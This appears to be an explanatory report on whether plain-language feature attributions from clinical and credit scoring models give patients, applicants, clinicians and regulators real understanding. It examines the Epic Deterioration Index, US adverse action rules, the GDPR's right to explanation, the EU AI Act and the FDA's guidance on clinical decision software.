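# Plain-language feature attributions in regulated decisions: whether they give the understanding that regulators, practitioners and affected people need

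## What is a plain-language attribution, and what counts as understanding a decision?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to score people, for example on how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, how likely a patient is to get worse overnight, or whether a benefit claim needs further review. A plain-language attribution is a short statement of how much each recorded fact about a person counted toward one such score. Some give a percentage, such as "heart failure accounts for 57% of this patient's excess risk". Others list reasons without numbers. They are meant to help someone who cannot read the model understand what it did in one case. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on what "understand" means, and lawmakers, nurses and refused applicants do not all mean the same thing by it.

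### A hospital score and a credit refusal

The Epic Deterioration Index is a warning score that estimates a hospital inpatient's risk of going into cardiac arrest, dying, moving to intensive care or needing an emergency "rapid response" team at the bedside. It comes with the patient-record software of Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. At Stanford, the software turns 31 clinical measures into a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*).

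The score comes with a breakdown. According to Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), the tool shows users the relative contribution of each measure to the prediction, which the hospital hoped would help doctors and nurses agree about a patient's risk. A tip sheet for doctors, Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), points them to a page in the chart with the score and its "contributing factors". The inputs it lists are ordinary bedside facts: age, recent vital signs and lab results, extra oxygen, a standard scale of consciousness, a nurse's or doctor's neurological check. (Houston Methodist counts 16 variables where Stanford counts 31.)

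A US lender that refuses someone credit must give them an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, which are the main factors behind the refusal and need not include numbers. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article for bank compliance staff in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the 1976 Senate report behind the requirement. The report gives three examples of a useful reason: a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, and finances that are already over-extended. The senators expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". But the article explains that, under the official commentary on the rule, a lender does not have to describe how or why a listed factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can easily tell applicants where their credit status is deficient without telling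 them how.

The hospital display gives relative weights and the credit notice gives none, but neither shows how a change in one factor would change the result. A nurse can see that breathing rate contributed most to a score, but not what the score would be if the patient took two fewer breaths a minute. An applicant whose reason is "short residence" does not learn whether one more year at the same address would be enough.

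### Features, scores, thresholds and attributions

A model of this kind takes in a person's features, each a recorded fact such as income or a kidney test result, and outputs a single number, the risk score. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function *f* and the person's features as *x*, so the score is *f(x)*. To reach a decision, someone compares the score with a threshold *t*. In their loan example, an applicant gets the loan if *f(x)* ≥ *t* and is refused otherwise.

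People choose the cutoff *t*, often for reasons that have little to do with the person being scored. Stanford chose 65 for the deterioration index. About one in five patients flagged at that cutoff deteriorated within the next 6 to 18 hours, and the flag caught only about one in five of all the patients who deteriorated. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that RWJBarnabas Health, which runs the index in 11 hospitals, alerts its rapid response teams when a patient scores above 60.

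Staffing can also affect whether a patient is flagged. Epic also sells a score for the risk that a patient will be back in hospital soon after discharge. Staff at Duke estimated that they could give extra help to a quarter of the patients going home, so they set the "high risk" threshold at 21, which captured the top quarter (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical...*). At RWJBarnabas, the red band for Epic's readmission score starts at 41, where about half the patients came back, according to RWJBarnabas Health's *SBAR*, a one-page staff briefing. A patient with a score of 30 would be red at Duke and yellow at RWJBarnabas, though the comparison is rough because RWJBarnabas tuned the model to its own patients and the two scales may not match. Still, part of the reason the system flags a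 patient is the number of case managers the hospital has, which no list of the patient's own features includes.

A feature attribution divides a model's score for one case among the features, giving each a number for its contribution relative to a reference case, such as an average patient. The online calculator in *COVID-19 mortality risk assessment* (2020) draws a bar for each of a patient's features, red if the feature raises the risk above the population baseline and blue if it lowers it. The width of the bar is proportional to the contribution. For the man in the published example, age and blood oxygen raised the risk, while temperature and glucose lowered it.

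The designers of a sepsis warning system called TREWS used a similar calculation but showed much less of it. They calculated how much a patient's predicted risk would change if the population average replaced each value in turn, then ranked the results. Clinicians saw only a star beside the top few, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). Bars, stars, percentages and sentences can all present the results of much the same calculation.

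A plain-language attribution describes the model's arithmetic. SHAP, the most widely used family of attribution methods, calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (2026) warns clinicians against reading these contributions as causal relationships between features and the outcome. "Heart failure accounts for 57% of the excess risk" describes how the model calculated its estimate, though it sounds like a claim about the patient's heart.

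Explaining one decision also differs from explaining a model. An attribution covers one person at one moment, and for the deterioration index it can change within 15 minutes. An account of the whole model would cover which features it uses, how they combine across everybody, and how often the result is right. Duke's readmission model, for example, used whether the patient had any earlier order for an electrocardiogram. Gallagher and colleagues suspected that this feature contributed little to the predictions there because nearly every Duke inpatient has such an order, which a reader could not learn from one patient's list.

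Many attributions are post-hoc explanations, computed after the fact for a model too complex to read directly. The Epic index, however, is a form of logistic regression. Roughly, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk, which anyone with the weights could follow. But Epic treats such details as proprietary, at least for the readmission score, which is also a regression model. The Duke team could not publish that model's variables or weights, and they blurred the risk variables in their picture of the screen at Epic's request. An attribution may therefore be all that readers get, whether the model is too complex to read or its details are proprietary.

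### Four readers

The affected person is the applicant, patient or claimant. Günther and colleagues suppose that a loan applicant might want to know about their own future, specifically whether earning more would be enough to get the loan.

The practitioner is the nurse, doctor, loan officer or caseworker who sees the score and has to act on it. In *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held workshops with staff who help plan discharges at Duke, where use of the readmission score had been falling. A physical therapist wanted to know more about what contributed to the score and whether any of it related to discharge. A physician had time only for scores that "directly affect our decision-making in that exact moment".

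Inside the firm or hospital there is also a model checker, whose job is to find out whether the model works before and after it goes live. Stanford's team tested the deterioration index on 6,232 hospital stays of its own. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect, it scored 0.71, lower than the figure Epic had reported. (Stanford had set a harder task: it asked for warnings at least six hours ahead.)

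The outside supervisor is a bank examiner, a health regulator or a data protection authority. This reader may never meet the person being scored, and cares about how the model behaves across everyone it scores. The 1976 Senate report was partly concerned with this kind of oversight. It reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their refusals will be less inclined to discriminate. On that view, requiring a notice helps prevent discrimination even if the applicant throws the notice away.

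### What a reader who understands can do

Testing what someone can do is easier than testing whether they understand, so it helps to break understanding down into abilities. Six matter for these readers.

The most modest kind of understanding is *knowing which facts the model used*. An applicant who reads "short residence in the area" can check whether the lender has her address history right. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), a statement of how the company manages risk in its predictive tools, promises roughly this kind of understanding. It offers visual aids and notification text "to help users understand the factors considered".

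*Predicting how the output would change* is harder. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would affect the predicted outcome. A simple test is to change one fact, ask the reader how the score will change, and compare the answer with the model's new score.

For the affected person, prediction matters mostly as a step toward *acting to change the decision*, which specialists call recourse. Counterfactual explanations serve this purpose most directly, because they state a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000 and reapply.

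*Contesting the decision* means showing that it was wrong and getting it reversed. This differs from recourse, though people confuse the two, because an applicant who starts saving $10,000 has accepted the refusal. An applicant whose file still lists a debt she paid off years ago has reason to contest it, and she needs to find the error and show that it affected the decision.

Practitioners in particular need to know when to override the score. In a pilot of the deterioration index at the Mayo Clinic, fewer than one in five patients with a score above 60 went on to have an adverse event, so staff had to disagree with high scores routinely. Meehan, Core and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm* that users disliked not being able to see how the software calculates the score. Users also complained that scores stayed high in patients with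 chronic conditions who were not getting worse, and were low in some patients who clearly were. In the survey afterwards, 59% of the nurses said the score did not help with care, compared with 19% of the doctors and other providers. A nurse who understood the index in the sense that matters here would be able to tell at the bedside whether a patient's score was misleadingly high or low.

The last task is *supervising the model*, which falls to the checker and the regulator. They need to know whether the model is accurate, whether it treats groups fairly and whether it has drifted. At Duke, a working group met every quarter to review score distributions, accuracy and thresholds. Such reviews draw on thousands of cases and their outcomes, whereas a single explanation, however good, covers only one case.

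### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can leave a reader with a strong sense of understanding but none of these abilities. Günther and colleagues imagine the refused applicant with $4,000 making a sensible plan to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and reapply at 34 with the full $14,000. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older and better paid won't count against her. Both assumptions hold for some models, but either can fail if the model's boundary between yes and no is jagged. She can't tell from the bank's explanation which kind of model she is dealing with, so she would feel that she understood the decision equally well in either case.

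Something similar can happen to professionals. Some of the Duke staff suggested that more people would use the readmission score if its factors matched what they already believed put a patient at risk. That wish is reasonable, but a list that matches a clinician's beliefs will probably feel clear to her whether or not it describes the model. Experimenters therefore measure people's sense of understanding separately from their actual understanding.

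Good patient outcomes do not show that staff understand a score either. Gallo and colleagues estimated that Stanford's alerts cut emergency escalations by 10.4 percentage points among patients right at the threshold (with a wide margin of error, from 0.8 to 20.1). Pennic reports that deaths among high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the rollout. These results reflect the score, alert and bedside response together, and Gallo and colleagues did not try to work out which part helped. Stanford's alert gave staff the level of risk and the next steps but no reasons, so the hospital could have benefited even if nobody on the ward understood the score.

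Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that researchers have been building explanations without first asking what it is to understand a model or a decision. On his pragmatic account, what counts as a good explanation depends on who the audience is and what they need it for, and a simplified picture of the model can give real understanding even if it is not strictly true. He also holds that no one can make sense of a single decision after the fact without an approximate grasp of the whole model. If he is right, an attribution alone is not enough. But this condition looks too strong for some of the abilities above. The woman with the wrongly recorded debt can do a lot just by knowing that the debt counted against her, even if she has no picture of the model. The condition is much more plausible for prediction and override.

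Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) is about scientists who use models to learn about the world. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity. Her point applies less to refused applicants, most of whom want to know about the bank. But it does apply to a doctor who reads that heart failure accounts for 57% of a patient's excess risk and starts thinking about the patient's heart. The doctor needs the percentage to be right about the model, and also needs separate medical evidence that the model reflects something real.

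So we need to find out whether a sentence like that one is true of the model and, if it is, which of the six abilities it gives the patient, the nurse, the model checker and the regulator.

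## What must people be told when a model decides against them?

In both the US and the EU, people have a right to some explanation when a model's score counts against them, but the rules differ on what it has to contain. For example, a lender might refuse a loan and tell the applicant: "Time at your address accounts for 37% of the gap between your score and the average applicant's, existing debts for 35%, and time in your job for 28%." This is a fairly good plain-language attribution because it names its reference case (the average applicant). Assuming for now that it describes the model correctly, it would probably satisfy the US rule, but it is much less clear whether it would satisfy the EU's.

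### The US duty to give reasons

The US rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. In 1976 the Senate gave the rule two aims, preventing discrimination and educating applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for the regulation since 2011, adds a third aim, helping people get lenders' mistakes corrected. Between them, Congress and the CFPB therefore expect one short notice to support supervision, recourse and contestability.

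A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be "specific" and must be the principal ones. The official comments on the rule, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, add that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

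Beyond that, the lender can leave out a great deal. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the comments discourage giving more than four, on the ground that a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that the period was too short, but with "age of automobile", another example in the comments, an applicant could not tell whether the lender thought her car too old or too new.

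Many applicants also get a second list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score has to disclose the score and, in order of importance, up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries into the applicant's credit file. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, since the credit score may be only one of the things it considered.

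### Picking the reasons from a score

The comments describe two methods, both dating from 1982, for turning a score into a list of reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

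The two comparisons can disagree. In the invented example below, the pass mark is 60 points.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 33 | 35 |
| Time in job | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 35 | 61 | 78 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 7 points short on her address, 13 on her debts and 6 on her job, so debts come first, at 50% of the gap. Compared with all applicants, she is short by 16, 15 and 12, so her address comes first, at 37%. The sample sentence uses the second comparison, but the lender could just as properly have used the first. She is told about all three factors either way. If the model had thirty factors and there was room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison could decide which factors she is told about.

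The sample sentence should satisfy Regulation B if the model actually used these factors and they were the main ones. The lender would be telling her more than it has to, since the percentages are optional.

A feature attribution could be correct about an applicant's score and still be the wrong explanation of her refusal, if the score was not the reason for it. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the lender has to give reasons from the officer's review. If the lender automatically turns down anyone with a past bankruptcy, it has to name the bankruptcy.

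It is also unclear how the 1982 comparisons apply to rankings from SHAP and similar newer techniques. In its blog post *Innovation spotlight*, the CFPB listed this among the questions it wanted to explore, along with how accurate such techniques are on complex models.

### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

In the blog post, the CFPB was fairly relaxed about complex models, pointing out that lenders do not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness. This would help lenders if a model relied on unintuitive relationships. The CFPB later took a harder line. In a note now above the post, it calls the post incomplete and states that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons. The note refers readers to Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, in which the CFPB said that lenders have the same duties however complicated the model is, and cannot excuse themselves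 by saying they do not understand their own algorithm.

The CFPB (2024) addressed vague reasons in a second circular, 2023-03. It said a lender cannot rely on the checklist of common reasons for refusal in the CFPB's sample forms when the real reason is not on it. If a model turns someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender treats her profession as a guide to her future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to give the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods he bought. The CFPB reasoned that naming the factor exactly may be even more important because applicants have no right to hear why it matters.

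This is awkward for anyone writing plain-language attributions. A model may use dozens of variables about a person's card payments, and "spending habits" is a natural and readable summary of them, but it is too vague by the standard of the 2023 circular.

Neither circular is in force today, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 in a batch of 67 guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 one. The CFPB did not dispute the documents' contents, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its general explanation was that its policy is now not to issue guidance. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive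 Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

The withdrawal probably changed less than it seems, because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The Act still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B and its comments still require accurate ones. Regulation B also rules out ticking the closest box on the form when the real factor isn't listed. So a lender that cannot explain its model still has a legal problem. Lenders and applicants have lost the CFPB's opinion on cases like the profession and the shops, where specificity is a matter of degree. A court might well agree with the CFPB on those examples, but it would have to reach that conclusion from the text of the rule.

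### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The amending text in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changes sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15, but not section 1002.9, which covers notices.

The amendment left the notices unchanged, but they now do less to help anyone challenge discrimination, because it removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than others. An applicant will still learn that time at her address counted against her. But if that factor shuts out far more applicants of one race than another, the CFPB no longer regards the pattern as unlawful under the Act, unless the lender meant the factor to stand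 in for race. Senators took a different view in their 1976 report, writing that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices".

In May 2026 the CFPB also dropped reasons for refusal from the data it requires small-business lenders to report, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders must still give applicants their reasons (for larger businesses, sometimes only on request), but supervisors lose a way to compare reasons across many refusals.

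### A ten-euro phone contract

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who face a decision based solely on automated processing can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about how much that phrase covers. The Court of Justice gave the fullest answer so far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency's explanation was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided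 that the agency had met its duty, even though the agency had told her nothing new. CK went back to court.

The new court saw clear signs that the agency's explanation was contrary to the facts. The score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on a profile of her as someone who could not afford €10 a month.

"Equal weighting" is a crude sort of attribution. Even if it had been accurate, CK could have done little with it, because the agency could say the same to customers with excellent scores and customers with terrible ones. The sample sentence at the start of this section is better here because its percentages describe one applicant's shortfall. But CK's case also shows that an applicant has no way to tell whether such an explanation describes the calculation that led to the refusal or some other one.

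### What the Court of Justice required

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get much more: the personal data that went into her score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

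The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the information instead of adopting this list (paragraphs 55 and 56 of the judgment). The GDPR gives people the right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot use that right properly without understanding the reasons. The court therefore concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case.

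The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and it must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because an ordinary person could not follow it. At a minimum, people must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision, and a company must provide an explanation even if its model is complicated.

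In paragraph 62 the court gave one example of an explanation that might be enough for profiling like CK's. The company could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find this sufficient, so the judgment does not guarantee that such an explanation is enough or rule out other forms.

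The words "actually applied" mattered for CK because, if the agency's real profile of her differed from the "equal weighting" version, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real one and also explain the difference. The court did not give people a right to verify everything themselves. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs up how much the person may see. The court also held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

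The applicant can read the sample sentence in a few seconds and learn which of her data counted, but not what would have changed the result. In the example above, she could not work out from the percentages that she was 25 points below the pass mark, or how many points she would gain from another year at the same address. A lender following paragraph 62 would tell her something more like "with €3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan".

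It is still undecided whether the sample sentence is nonetheless enough. Much may depend on whether the applicant can use it to contest the refusal. She can if the lender has one of the three facts wrong, although the court pointed out that people have a separate right to see and check their data. If all three facts are right, she has very little to argue with. An attribution gives her more when it names a factor the lender should not use at all. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a rejection to which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40%. He notes that someone who learns from an explanation that a model discriminates by age has an argument to bring to court.

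The judgment also makes it harder for companies to explain only how their model works in general. Górski describes earlier rulings in which the Amsterdam court of appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that a company need disclose only the overall weight of each factor across all cases. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result in one's own case. An applicant can know that income carries half the weight in a model without knowing that her credit history decided her application.

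### The credit directive and the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply when a bank uses a score but an employee makes the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski explains, an agency's score now counts as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

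The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), applicable since 20 November 2026, goes further. Under Article 18(8), whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision.

Górski complains that nobody can tell what "logic", "significance" and "effects" mean in practice. A bank might read them as requiring only a statement that it used an AI system, or a list of the data that counted, or a full set of formulas. He suggests using the GDPR as a guide because its wording is so similar, which would make the reasoning from CK's case relevant. The sample sentence alone looks incomplete under the directive. It covers part of the logic but omits the risks of automated processing and how the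 score affected the decision, such as whether anyone below 60 points is automatically refused. A lender could add both in another sentence or two.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The sample sentence arguably gives the main elements, but it doesn't explain the system's role, because an applicant could not tell from it that a model was involved or whether a human looked at her file.

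An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so people probably cannot make much use of it until those duties apply.

It is also disputed whether Article 86 applies to credit scoring, even though the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where, and "only to the extent" that, other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that it does not apply, because the credit directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. That is a natural reading, but "to the extent" leaves some room for the opposite view. The directive entitles borrowers to an explanation of the *assessment*, while Article 86 covers the system's role in the whole procedure.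 If these are different things, a borrower could use Article 86 for whatever the directive leaves out. Górski's argument also only works for loans that the directive covers. People refused a public benefit cannot use the directive, so Article 86 may matter more to them than to borrowers.

### What legal experts made of sample explanations

The EU rules leave so much open that it helps to see how specialists apply them to real output. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed sample explanations to experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Each expert acted as in-house legal adviser to a bank that used a model trained on German credit data and refused a loan if the predicted risk reached 0.5.

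Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of a single refusal. The first of the three was a SHAP chart for that applicant. The second, from a method called DiCE, listed similar applicants who would have got the loan. The third, from a method called LORE, gave a rule that led to the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

The chart of the whole model did worst with the experts, who found it hard to understand and useless for exercising rights, and said it lacked any reference to the customer's own case. One suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a current account would improve the customer's chances. The experts preferred explanations of the individual decision, which fits the Court of Justice's later insistence on explaining the result.

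The SHAP chart for one applicant is the closest thing in the study to a plain-language attribution. Eight experts assessed it, and their comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". A small majority thought it gave too little information about the reasons for the decision. The experts split evenly on whether it would let the customer contest the refusal. One thought that customers would at least know where to inquire further, and that "they can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That is fair, since the rules let a person formally object to a decision without understanding it, but the Court of Justice had more than formal objection in mind.

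The DiCE lists did slightly better on contesting, with a small majority of the six experts who saw them finding them suitable. Most still thought the lists would be unclear to an average consumer. Opinions on the LORE rules, which only four experts saw, varied widely. State and colleagues could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. Whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer made no noticeable difference to the experts.

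With so few people, one expert can decide a "small majority", so these results are more useful as a guide to lawyers' reasoning than as a score for each method. Some complaints were also about charts. One expert thought plain written text would probably be more intelligible than the SHAP plot, and others asked for text alongside the DiCE and LORE output. This suggests that the experts would have found a sentence like the sample one easier to read than what they were shown.

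The experts' other main objection, which they strongly felt, was that the SHAP chart for a single applicant was inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Better wording would not have fixed this. One expert expected the DiCE explanation to please customers because it showed them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. A refused applicant has only her own explanation, and she would need to compare it with other people's to find out whether the lender treated her differently.

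## What must practitioners and supervisors be able to check?

A nurse sees scores for a whole ward, and a bank examiner can ask a lender for its records on every applicant, so both can find out whether a model works more easily than a refused applicant can. Regulators also expect more of them. They want clinicians to be able to review the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it, and financial supervisors need evidence about the entire model. A plain-language attribution gives clinicians part of what they need for that review, but it gives supervisors very little evidence about the model as a whole.

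### The FDA's test for clinical software

In the US, software that advises doctors and nurses is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria set by Congress. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

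A tool that fails the test counts as a device, which the FDA can oversee, but it is not banned. For tools that pass, Congress in effect left clinicians to do some of the checking that the FDA would otherwise do, which makes sense only if clinicians can do it.

The FDA recommends giving clinicians four kinds of information, and an attribution for one patient provides only some of it. This guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

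| What the FDA recommends telling the clinician | What an attribution for one patient supplies |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for | Nothing |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be | The names of some inputs, usually those that counted most |
| How the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies | Nothing |
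| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | Which of the patient's values counted most, but not usually which were missing or suspect |

An attribution fits best in the last row. The FDA adds that clinicians will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. An attribution gives clinicians similar but less complete information. A doctor who reads "Kidney function accounts for 30% of the excess risk" learns that the kidney test mattered, but not what rule or comparison made it matter.

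One of the FDA's examples is a tool that uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. To pass, the tool has to point out problems with the data, such as days with no step count or big swings from day to day. An attribution would show the step count's share of the result, but not whether the patient had worn the step counter for thirty days or for three.

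Another example comes close to testing how useful an attribution is. A tool suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA says the tool fails the fourth criterion for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information from the patient's record the tool considers. She isn't told how independent the validation data were from the development data, or how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. And she has no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

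An attribution would deal with the third problem and part of the first. It would not help with the second, so the doctor still could not judge whether the tool works for patients like hers.

Some tools base their recommendations on evidence outside the patient's record. The FDA describes software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The software fails the FDA's test because the doctor cannot get the full study reports and does not learn which studies most closely matched her patient. Telling her that age and diagnosis counted most would be true but not much help, because she needs to know which studies to read.

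The FDA says developers should provide the background information however complex the software is, and "whether or not it is proprietary". It is concerned with what the user can see, and does not list a model's weights among the things to disclose. A company as protective of its models as Epic could probably keep the weights secret and still satisfy the FDA.

### When there is no time to check

The FDA does not think any tool for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendation. One of the FDA's examples is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating. In the FDA's view, that software fails all four criteria.

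The Epic Deterioration Index uses a wider range of facts than this example does. But a high score on the index can trigger a call to a rapid response team, so it would be hard to argue that its use isn't time-critical. If its use is time-critical, no list of contributing factors, however clear, could make the index pass.

The FDA's reasoning depends on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The FDA argues that urgency makes both errors more likely.

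Which software counts as time-critical is not always clear. The FDA applies the term to software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will be hospitalised, but does not object on those grounds to a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A readmission score like Duke's falls in between. The National Law Review, commenting on an earlier version of the guidance from 6 January, warned that "time-critical" could cover many health care contexts. It also noted that the FDA had left in a reference to time pressure under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The 29 January revision removed such references from that section, though several examples still cite both criteria.

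The FDA may slightly underestimate what a hurried clinician can do. Some warnings come hours before a patient deteriorates, and a nurse with even ten minutes can read a list of five factors and look at the patient. She probably can't read a validation study in that time. For urgent tools, the attribution may be the only part of the recommended information that anyone uses at the bedside, so someone else must check the rest beforehand.

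### Rules on disclosing how a health model was built

A second set of US rules covers information that attributions leave out. These rules come from ONC, the federal health-IT office that certifies patient-record software. Its HTI-1 rule gave developers until the end of 2024 to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association. These attributes include the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers must also disclose whether the tool uses certain demographic data or social determinants of health, such as housing. Users must be able to get a plain-language description on the screen, by clicking through or by following a link.

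This information is the same for every patient, so almost none of it could come from an attribution. The two overlap slightly on demographic data. If "age" appears in a patient's list of factors, the doctor knows the model uses age. But she can't conclude that the model ignores ethnicity because it isn't listed, since it might have counted for little in this case.

ONC has proposed dropping these requirements in its HTI-5 rule. The proposal, described in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revise seven, and "fully remove" what ONC calls the AI model card. The change to decision-support tools would apply from the day a final rule takes effect, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. In August 2026 ONC's website still described HTI-5 as a proposal. Without a final rule, developers still have to provide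 the information.

According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons for the proposal are that nobody has shown that the cards are clinically useful and that the White House wants less regulation of AI. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC about the proposal.

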